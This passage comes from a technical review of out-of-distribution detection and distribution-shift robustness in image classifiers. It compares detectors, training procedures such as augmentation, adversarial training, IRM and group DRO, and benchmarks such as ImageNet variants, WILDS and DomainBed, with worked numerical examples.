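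Giving the detector the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, which it would not have in practice, lowered the average FPR95 to 13.8%, and to 6.0% for the best model. These models can therefore distinguish most of the objects, but only if the detector is given roughly the right names.

The 51% figure comes from images that people had already mistaken for an ImageNet class, so they are unusually hard and the figure doesn't estimate how often detectors fail in ordinary use. Whether these images are out-of-distribution also depends on the definition. They belong to no known class, but they were collected in the same way as the other ImageNet photographs, and the training set probably contains similar labelling errors. A detector that looks for unusual images might therefore not flag them. Rozumnyi and colleagues consider the shared collection process an advantage, because images from other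 collections may differ in style, and a detector can use that difference without recognising that the class is new.

### Rankings change with the data and the network

The best detector on one set is often not the best on another. Across the eleven older sets in the EVA02-L experiment, seven different detectors had the lowest FPR95 on at least one set. The best choice of unknown names also depends on the set. On the iNaturalist plants, dictionary names gave an FPR95 of 1.2% averaged over the eight vision-language models, while names of close relatives of ImageNet classes gave 40.4%. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the names of close relatives worked better.

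The differences are larger across kinds of shift. The table shows AUROC on BROAD for a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. Guille-Escuret and colleagues built the ensemble by fitting a model to several detectors' scores on familiar images. It flags inputs with unusual combinations of scores.

| Shift | Top probability | ViM | Mahalanobis, all layers | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
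| New classes | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial images | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic images | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Corrupted images | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Two or more known classes | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

ViM is the best of the four on new classes but close to chance on adversarial and synthetic images. The Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers detects corruption very well, but it usually rates photographs with several known objects as more familiar than ordinary ImageNet photographs, so its AUROC there is below 0.5. The ensemble is more consistent, though still weak on some shifts. A low score in this table is sometimes acceptable, because a system that should label synthetic cats "cat" doesn't need to flag them.

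The medical and industrial results vary just as much. Krumpl and colleagues report that the energy score has an AUROC of only 0.26 when the familiar images show wheat. If a wheat image is paired with an unfamiliar one, the score rates the unfamiliar image as more familiar about three times out of four. MDSEns, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, uses example OOD data to fit the weight of each layer. Its AUROC averages 0.98 on the medical sets and 0.54 on ImageNet. The best weights differed greatly between sets, with early layers most useful for some medical images and late layers for ImageNet. Even SSB-hard and NINCO, both near-OOD sets for ImageNet, led to different weights.

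Krumpl and colleagues tried to avoid this tuning with a detector called PRISM. It joins features from early and late layers into one vector, computes a single Mahalanobis distance in the directions where training features vary most, and multiplies it by the squared length of the part of the vector outside those directions. With the same settings everywhere, PRISM reached an AUROC of 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.95 on the medical sets and 0.97 on the industrial ones. This is good evidence that a detector can work across domains without tuning on OOD examples, although Krumpl and colleagues ran the comparison themselves.

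Results also depend on the network. ASH, which removes or changes some of a network's internal activations, has a far-OOD AUROC of 0.96 with a ResNet-50 in the comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues, but 0.52 with a vision transformer. Results can also differ between papers for the same detector and type of network. For the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50, Yahiaoui and colleagues report 0.55 on near-OOD and 0.74 on far-OOD images, while Krumpl and colleagues report an average of 0.90 over near, far and extreme OOD. Adding a perfect score on extreme images to the results from Yahiaoui and colleagues would raise their average to no more than 0.77, so the difference probably comes from the trained weights or another detail of the set-up. A benchmark result is therefore weak evidence about how a detector will perform in a new application unless the network and the expected shifts are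 similar.

### Information missing from the features

Li and colleagues argue that many of these failures occur because detectors measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution. Detectors that use a classifier's features measure whether those features are far from the ones seen in training, and detectors that use logits measure whether the classifier is uncertain which known label to choose. Li and colleagues call the premise of relying on such classifiers "fundamentally flawed".

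In one simple demonstration, a small network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified 95% of test images correctly. It was then tested on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

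Li and colleagues also estimated how much information is missing from larger networks. For each of four ImageNet classifiers and each OOD set, they trained a linear classifier on features labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. They called it an oracle because a real detector would not have the labelled OOD examples. Even the oracle could not clearly separate ImageNet from difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD. They describe its remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. This is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a detector that can draw a curved one, such as a nearest-neighbour detector, might in principle do better.

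Detectors also performed worse than the oracle, often because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each normally distributed with a variance of 1, and unfamiliar inputs differ only by a shift of 3 in one of them. If a detector uses only that feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 1 for familiar inputs and 10 for unfamiliar ones. If it uses all 100, the averages are 100 and 109, but the squared distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of about 14, so the difference of 9 is easy to miss.

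To measure this effect, Li and colleagues used both familiar and unfamiliar images to find the main directions in which the features vary. They then kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

The gain depended on knowing the OOD data. Directions that helped one vision transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using only familiar data, but on the transformers they did little better than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, or did worse.

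Larger networks reduce both problems slowly. Li and colleagues tested twelve models, the largest being a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle still had an error of more than 5%, meaning it would rank more than one in 20 pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image in the wrong order. The best ordinary detector did worse, but much of the difference disappeared when Li and colleagues chose the features with knowledge of the OOD data. Similarly, on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the correct names made detection much easier. In both experiments, the model contained useful information that the detector could not use without information about the unfamiliar inputs.

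### Ambiguous images and confident mistakes

Detectors that use logits cannot draw on information missing from the features, and they also do not distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard on it. A classifier may split its probability among the correct labels, which makes the photograph look unfamiliar to the detector.

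Li and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one label. Classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs. With just these photographs as the familiar images, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. This is a failure for detecting new classes, but not necessarily for detecting errors.

Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar images. A small network trained to separate cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Larger ImageNet classifiers were often confident about striped patterns from the Textures dataset, and logit-based detectors did no better than chance on those patterns. Across 14 classifiers and three OOD sets, the top-probability score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and other logit-based scores averaged over 60%.

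Combining feature-based and logit-based detectors could help if they failed on different images. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to the top-probability score, which improved detection on Textures for some models but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a model gives a dog the same features as a cat, it also gives them the same logits, so combining the two scores doesn't help tell them apart.

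### Why more data can make detection worse

Some detectors use *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the right model given limited training data. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the part that would remain even if the right model were known, for example because a photograph is too blurred. One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several classifiers and compare their predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability, and

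epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose two cat-and-dog classifiers are given a picture of an airplane. One predicts "cat" with probability 0.9, and the other predicts "dog" with probability 0.9. Their average prediction gives each class a probability of 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.325, so the epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.368. If training on more cats and dogs makes both classifiers predict "cat" with probability 0.9, the epistemic uncertainty falls to 0, even though the airplane is as unfamiliar as before.

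Li and colleagues observed this effect when they kept the features of a trained network fixed and estimated a range of plausible final layers for classifying airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the plausible layers became more alike and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single classifier. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the right measure, because with unlimited familiar data it would imply that unfamiliar inputs do not exist.

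The argument is most convincing for a simple final layer, because enough data can determine its weights. Large networks may make the same predictions on all familiar inputs and still differ on unfamiliar ones, so their epistemic uncertainty need not disappear everywhere. More data can weaken the score, but by how much probably depends on the model.

### Why a better density model can detect worse

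Generative models have a different problem, which Li and colleagues illustrate with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs come from N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs come from N(2,1). The density model is N(μ,1), and a detector flags inputs that have a low density under this model.

The most accurate density model has μ = 0. It gives 2 and −2 the same density, so the detector scores them as equally unfamiliar. But 2 is about 7 times as probable under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as probable under the familiar one. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x, so the ideal detector scores larger numbers as more unfamiliar.

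A model with a very negative μ produces almost this ranking, because its density falls steadily as x increases over the range where the data lie. The effect on AUROC can be calculated exactly. Let x be a random familiar input and y a random unfamiliar one. The model gives y a lower density than x when

(y − x)(y + x − 2μ) > 0

The two factors are independent and normally distributed, both with variance 2, and have means of 2 and 2 − 2μ. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, then

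AUROC = Φ(√2) · Φ(√2(1 − μ)) + [1 − Φ(√2)] · [1 − Φ(√2(1 − μ))]

This is 0.855 for μ = 0 and 0.919 for μ = −1, and it approaches 0.921 as μ goes to minus infinity. Lowering μ therefore improves the detector even though it makes the model worse at describing familiar inputs.

A more accurate model of familiar data can thus be a worse detector for a particular kind of unfamiliar data, but that isn't a reason to use bad density models. If the unfamiliar inputs came from N(−2,1) instead, a very negative μ would give an AUROC of 0.079, while μ = 0 would still give 0.855. The better choice depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are, which the designer usually doesn't know.

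Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real models. When they gradually replaced the covariance matrix of the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance with an identity matrix, the model described ImageNet features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better. They also tested a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. It performed reasonably on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, because it could often reconstruct noisy textures it had never seen in training.

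Another difficulty is choosing how much detail to model. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model of breed frequencies would therefore rate almost every dog as much more unfamiliar than a cat. A model of species frequencies would not, but choosing it requires deciding in advance that differences between breeds don't matter.

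### Is the premise fundamentally flawed?

The experiments show convincingly that a classifier's features and logits can lack the information needed for detection. It is less clear that the whole approach is a mistake, since Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Among the 54 models they tested, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were usually better at detection. Above about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data made a large difference on ImageNet-OOD, and models pretrained on ImageNet-21k improved sharply.

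They treat these models as a special case because ImageNet-21k contains the images in ImageNet-OOD. This is a fair objection to using the result to measure performance on entirely new objects, but it matters less to someone who only needs to know that none of the available labels fits. If pretraining has taught a cat-and-dog classifier what a wolf looks like, a detector may be able to use that knowledge even though the classifier has no label for wolves. Broad pretraining can reduce the number of inputs that are new to the network, though it cannot cover everything.

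Some of the missing information may also remain in earlier layers. On the medical sets, Krumpl and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.95 for PRISM, compared with 0.84 for Mahalanobis++, which uses only late features. But on ImageNet, both have 0.90. Yahiaoui and colleagues also found mixed results with a detector that checks whether features stay within the ranges seen in training. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, adding earlier layers raised its far-OOD AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90 but lowered its near-OOD AUROC from 0.80 to 0.77. Earlier layers mostly describe edges, colours and textures, which near-OOD images tend to share with familiar ones.

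A detector can also be useful even if it is not reliable on every kind of input. Suppose a system receives 1,000 photographs, 100 of which belong to new classes, and its threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. With an FPR95 of 61%, it rejects 39 of the new-class photographs and 45 familiar ones. Rejecting 84 photographs at random would catch only about 8 from new classes. With an FPR95 of 17%, the system would catch 83 new-class photographs and still reject 45 familiar ones.

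The detectors help less when new classes are rare, because most of the photographs they reject are then familiar. Either detector might still be worthwhile if a person can easily check the rejected photographs and a wrong label would do serious harm. But the photographs that either detector accepts may still be unfamiliar, especially where new classes are likely to resemble the known ones.

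## What makes predictions more robust when the architecture and training data are fixed?

A different training procedure can make a classifier much more accurate on corrupted photographs, especially if the training includes similar changes. For natural shifts, such as photographs from a new camera or a new place, the gain is usually at most a few percentage points.

"Fixed" here means that the network keeps the same architecture and learns from the same underlying examples, while the training procedure changes. The standard procedure is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which chooses the network's weights θ to minimise the average loss on the n training examples:

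R(θ) = (1/n) Σⱼ L(f_θ(xⱼ), yⱼ)

Here f_θ(xⱼ) is the prediction for example xⱼ, yⱼ is the correct label, and L measures how wrong the prediction is. If nearly all the cats in the training data sit on sofas, a network can reach a low average loss partly by recognising sofas. The association between cats and sofas is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

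### How the benchmarks differ

Many robustness tests start from ImageNet because researchers can run existing ImageNet classifiers on shifted images of the same classes. The WILDS and DomainBed benchmarks instead supply their own training data, divided into *domains* such as hospitals or artistic styles. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which measures a model's accuracy on one domain after training it on all the others in the dataset.

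| Benchmark | What changes |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic noise, blur, weather and other corruptions, 19 kinds at five strengths |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 new photographs, collected by the original procedure about a decade later |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs of 200 classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them |
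| WILDS | Ten real-world datasets, with changes such as new hospitals, camera traps or years |
| DomainBed | Seven image datasets, with changes of style, location, source, rotation or colour |

Classifiers lose accuracy on ImageNetV2, even though it looks like the mildest of these shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that people do about equally well on the original ImageNet photographs and the new ones, so the new ones are not simply harder.

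Nearly all of these are covariate shifts. Colored MNIST, a DomainBed dataset of handwritten digits, is an exception. The digits' colour predicts the label in the training domains, but this relationship reverses in the hardest test domain, so P(y|x) changes along with the inputs.

A single score can combine different kinds and strengths of shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) points out that many ImageNet-R pictures change an object's shape and the viewpoint as well as the artistic style, so a low score doesn't show that style alone is the problem. Which classifier does best on ImageNet-C can also depend on how strong the corruption is.

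### Robustness beyond higher accuracy

A classifier that improves on ordinary photographs usually improves on shifted ones too. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues defined *effective robustness*:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is a model's ID accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy under shift, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy under shift expected from its ID accuracy. The estimate of β comes from a line fitted to the rescaled ID and shifted accuracies of 78 models with no special robustness training.

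Suppose ordinary models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet usually score 63% on ImageNetV2, and those with 80% usually score 68%. A new training procedure raises a network's accuracy from 76% to 80% on ImageNet and from 63% to 69% on ImageNetV2. We would expect 5 of the 6 points gained on ImageNetV2 from the higher ImageNet accuracy alone. The network's effective robustness is the remaining 69 − 68 = 1 point.

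A procedure can also have positive effective robustness while lowering a model's shifted accuracy. Suppose another procedure takes the same network to 70% standard accuracy and 60% shifted accuracy, and the line predicts 56% under shift. Its effective robustness is 4 points, even though its shifted accuracy fell by 3. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy, which here is −3. A useful procedure should improve both. Requiring this avoids a problem with definitions based only on consistency, such as the one in Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, under which a model that performs equally badly everywhere counts as robust.

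*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" differently, to mean accuracy under shift divided by ID accuracy. By that definition, the first network above went from 0.83 to 0.86. These ratios are not comparable with the 1 point above.

### Training on altered images

Data augmentation alters training images while keeping their labels, so that the network learns to predict the same label despite the alteration. AugMix, which Dan Hendrycks and others introduced in 2020, puts each photograph through several random chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels, and blends the results with the original. An extra loss term penalises the network for giving different class probabilities to versions of the same photograph. DeepAugment creates stranger distortions by passing photographs through another neural network after randomly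 altering that network's internal computations.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) provides the cleanest comparison of such methods. It collected 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in training, excluded any trained on external data, and ran all the tests on one system with identical image processing. The table shows the accuracy of some of these models in per cent.

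| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 76.2 | 63.1 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 65.4 | 50.8 | 41.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 63.7 | 59.5 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial, changes up to 1/255 | 72.0 | 59.2 | 38.8 | 41.0 |
| Adversarial, changes up to 4/255 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Updated standard recipe | 80.3 | 69.6 | 50.0 | 41.6 |

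Training with DeepAugment and AugMix gives about 184 more correct answers per 1,000 corrupted photographs than the original training procedure. A detector that rejected the corrupted photographs would have withheld those answers. On ImageNetV2, however, it raises accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Gavrikov and Keuper found that the combined method gained 18.4 points on ImageNet-C and 11.6 points on ten corruptions that other researchers had chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, so the gain does not come only from training on the same corruptions. Longer training probably explains little of AugMix's advantage. The AugMix model trained for 180 passes through the data, but doubling the training of PixMix, a similar method, from 90 to 180 passes added only about one point on ImageNet-C.

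Augmentation doesn't strictly keep the training data fixed, because it creates new inputs. It also adds knowledge, since someone has to decide that a rotated cat is still a cat. PixMix goes further by blending photographs with fractals and other patterned pictures from outside the training set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features. With luck, it removes spurious correlations that will change in use, and accuracy under shift improves, but it can also remove useful features. A fruit sorter that learns to ignore colour may work better with a new camera but be worse at telling ripe fruit from unripe.

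*Adversarial training* alters each image in the most damaging way available within a limit ε:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where no pixel changes by more than ε

The inner maximisation searches for the small change δ, within a set limit, that raises the loss most. This usually takes several steps, each of which moves the pixels in the direction that increases the loss and then brings δ back within the limit if necessary. The outer minimisation trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. With a limit of 1/255 of the pixel range, adversarial training raised accuracy under Gavrikov and Keuper's mild attack from 18.4% to 66.4%. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 4.8 points but lowered it on the other three benchmarks in the table. The accuracy losses were much larger with the higher limit.

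Taori and colleagues found a similar trade-off for video. They took frames that look almost the same to people and counted a classifier as correct only if it was right on the frame it found hardest. On one video dataset, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. Their accuracy fell less than expected between easy and hard frames, but they still classified fewer of the hard frames correctly than an ordinary model did.

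The last model in the table combines several improvements to standard training, including a longer schedule, blended images and averaged weights. It had the highest ImageNetV2 accuracy of all 48 models. Its higher accuracy on ordinary photographs probably accounts for most of that gain.

Gavrikov and Keuper also tested a popular explanation of these results, that networks generalise badly because they recognise textures where people recognise shapes. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, people choose the shape in 96% of their correct decisions, and the original ResNet-50 in 21%. Training only on stylised images raised the network's figure to 81%, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 60.2% and ImageNet-C accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 4 points, which makes sense because a cartoon cat has a cat's shape but not its fur. Neither the preference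 for texture nor the other differences from human vision that they measured explained robustness in general.

### Training across domains

If the training data come with domain labels, a procedure can use the differences between domains. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

minimise over θ the largest of R₁(θ), R₂(θ), …, R_G(θ)

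where R_g is the average loss on group g. Suppose 950 examples have a loss of 0.2 and 50 have a loss of 2.0. ERM works on an average of 0.29 and can do well by improving the large group, while group DRO works on the 2.0. In practice, it gives more weight to groups with higher losses as training proceeds. It protects against a change in how common the groups are, but a new domain need not resemble any of them.

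*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) instead looks for features that have the same relationship to the label in every domain. More exactly, it learns features such that a single final layer is the best one for all training domains at once. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the standard example, in which a number E differs between domains:

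x₁ = N(0, E²), y = x₁ + N(0, E²), x₂ = y + N(0, 1)

Here x₁ causes y, and y causes x₂. The best prediction of y from x₁ alone is x₁ in every domain. The best prediction from both features is (x₁ + E²x₂)/(1 + E²), which gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in a domain where E = 1, but 0.2 and 0.8 where E = 2. IRM should therefore keep x₁ and discard x₂.

Discarding x₂ reduces accuracy when its relationship to the target stays the same. In the domain with E = 2, the invariant prediction has a mean squared error of 4, while 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ has an error of 0.8. But if the sign of x₂ flips in a new domain with the same E, the second prediction's error rises to about 24, while the invariant prediction's stays at 4. IRM is worthwhile only if such changes are likely or severe enough to justify the loss of accuracy elsewhere.

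Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on DomainBed to compare ERM with eight alternatives. These included group DRO, IRM and CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of the features match across domains. They gave every method the same architecture, augmentation and number of attempts to find good settings. The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets when they chose the settings with data from the training domains and with data from the test domain, which a designer would not normally have.

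| Method | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average. The ERM baseline also outperformed the best earlier published results on the four datasets where the two were compared. The paper attributes the baseline's strength to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledges that some rival methods might also benefit from these changes.

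Colored MNIST shows how much the choice of settings matters. IRM averaged 51.8% and ERM 52.0% with settings chosen on the training domains, compared with 70.2% and 58.5% with settings chosen on the test domain. IRM could find a better solution, but accuracy on the training domains gave no reason to select it because colour was useful there. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results for the reversed domain alone, where ERM, IRM and group DRO all scored about 21% and the paper's new method reached 59.9%. The training domains therefore seem to contain enough information to do better.

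Penalising differences between domains can also interfere with learning the task. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that minimising the loss and the penalty together can raise the training loss enough to hurt accuracy on both old and new domains. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training loss above its minimum.

Recent results mostly agree with the DomainBed comparison, although some methods now have a small lead over ERM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies on PACS, the DomainBed dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 83.5% for CORAL. Among newer methods, Fishr, which matches the variation of gradients across domains, scored 85.5%, and SAGM, which favours weights whose neighbours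 also have a low loss, scored 86.4%. SAGM's lead of 2.6 points over ERM is modest given the reported uncertainties of 0.8 for ERM and 1.2 for SAGM.

The pattern extends to text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that use a language model's internal features to recognise malicious prompts. For one model, accuracy was 8.4 points lower on datasets left out of training than on the ordinary test. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on the left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing the features that identify the dataset had the worst result, probably because those features also helped to identify malicious prompts.

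*Weight averaging* is perhaps the simplest method in this group, and it leaves the training data unchanged. It saves the network's weights at many points during training and uses their average, θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θ_T)/T, as the final network. The saved weights tend to lie around the edges of a low-loss region, so their average lies nearer the middle, where small changes in the weights affect the loss less. A distribution shift changes the loss somewhat as a small change in the weights would, which is one reason to expect the averaged network to be more robust. In 2021 Junbum Cha and colleagues reported that their version, SWAD, averaged 66.9% accuracy on five DomainBed datasets, about three points more than ordinary training. The averaged network still makes a prediction for every input and needs no extra computation to make it.

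### Rebalancing the data and retraining the last layer

Some researchers measure accuracy on the group where a spurious correlation misleads the network. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of the label and the spurious attribute, here the type of bird and its background. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, usually waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Because these groups are small, average accuracy can be high even when worst-group accuracy is low.

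One way to make predictions more robust is to show the network rare groups more often, but these groups are hard to find when nobody has labelled the backgrounds. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, starts from a fully trained network that classifies the training examples correctly in both common and rare groups. The network has learned a shared rule for the common groups but has fitted the rare examples more or less one by one, so its predictions on them should be more fragile. Kumar applies the same small change to every training image and finds the images whose predictions flip. Rebalancing the data towards these images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

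This is a large improvement without any new data, which seems to conflict with the DomainBed results. However, the Waterbirds training set already contains some landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Rebalancing makes better use of these examples, which it could not do for a background absent from the data.

*Last-layer retraining* relies on the network having learned the right features but weighted them badly. It leaves the earlier layers unchanged and fits a new final layer on data in which the groups are equally common. Suppose feature s describes the bird and b the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and the original layer computes s + 2b. A waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In balanced data the background doesn't help to predict the label, so its weight falls towards zero and the same features give the right answer. Polina Kirichenko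 and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, reported that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from about 75% to about 93%.

That result does not come from the training procedure alone, because the method usually takes its balanced examples from a separate set with group labels. It also needs enough of these examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several datasets in which each rare group had only two examples. Both last-layer retraining and group DRO performed poorly, and accuracy was much higher on the validation data than on the test data. With so few examples, an extensive search for good settings can pick a model that classifies both examples in a rare group correctly by chance.

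Changing ordinary training settings may also help. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that taking larger steps during training makes models more robust to spurious correlations, without group labels or new examples. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two vision-language models were fine-tuned on examples of many different spurious correlations. They became more accurate on kinds of spurious correlation they had not seen in training, but less accurate on ordinary images.

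### When accuracy predicts robustness

Most of the methods so far aim to lift a model above the line that relates shifted accuracy to ID accuracy. Two large comparisons suggested that models rarely rise above it. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 with training or architecture designed for robustness, under 213 conditions. On ImageNetV2 and other naturally shifted photographs, almost all of these models stayed close to the line. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

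Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and a wider range of shifts. After rescaling accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, they found that a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on WILDS satellite images from later years. Tuning the settings, training for longer or using more of the same training data moved a model along the line but not above it.

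They also offer a simple model of why this might happen. The inputs in each of two classes follow a normal distribution. The shift multiplies the distance between the class means by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the means in a random direction. With many features, a linear classifier is almost unaffected by the random direction, and

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% in-distribution (ID) accuracy gets about 81.5% under shift, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%. The training method affects accuracy under shift only by changing ID accuracy.

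The formula requires the classifier to be independent of the direction of the shift. If pretraining data contain information about that direction, a model can lie above the line. This may also explain the results for augmentation, which supplies such information for corruptions but not for the unknown differences between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Miller and colleagues also show that the linear relationship can fail if noise changes the relative spread of different features. In that case, a standard penalty on large weights makes a linear classifier more robust.

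Models with similar ID accuracy can still differ widely under distribution shift. In Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset for detecting tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy had anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at a new hospital. Strong augmentation reduced this variation but didn't eliminate it. On this dataset, the training procedure, and even its random starting point, can greatly affect accuracy at a new hospital.

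In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenge what the line means. They searched the usual test sets for groups of images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. An overall score can hide such groups. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 shifted images right and model B, which has higher ID accuracy, gets 80. On 30 of those images, A could get 20 right and B only 12, if A gets 50 of the other 70 right and B gets 68.

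Every dataset examined contained subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift, though the sizes of these subsets varied a lot. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies across models was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a subset with 55,000 of its 71,433 images. On PACS, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation had only 250 of 3,929 images.

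Finding a negative correlation is less surprising than it sounds, because the search looks for one. To guard against chance, Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models they had not used to select it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images showed almost no correlation. This is good evidence that models with better average accuracy can be less accurate on many particular inputs. It is weaker evidence that a hospital would ever receive mainly those inputs, since the selected X-rays differ only modestly from the full set in the conditions they show.

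The same problem affects the comparison with ERM. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a test can measure the benefit of removing a spurious correlation only if that correlation changes enough to do harm. In a test that meets their conditions, ID and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, but in most popular benchmarks they do. ERM's good results may therefore be weak evidence of how it performs when a spurious correlation reverses.

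This is a serious objection to using DomainBed averages as evidence against IRM, but it doesn't show that IRM works in practice. Colored MNIST does reverse the correlation, and IRM still failed there unless the researchers chose its settings using test-domain data. Better benchmarks would show more clearly which methods can help, but a designer would still have to choose a method and its settings before seeing the new domain.

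### How much does more data add?

Larger and more varied training data sometimes produce bigger gains. On ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues report effective robustness of up to 29.1 points for models with extra training data, compared with 11.2 for DeepAugment and AugMix. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points, and its actual accuracy rose by 5.7 points. On ImageNetV2, the best models with extra data gained only 1 to 2 points of effective robustness, and one trained on 300 million images gained none.

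The amount of training data alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set to sizes between half and 1/32 of the original, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. Reducing the number of classes had the same result. These experiments only made ImageNet smaller, so they don't show the effect of adding different kinds of images.

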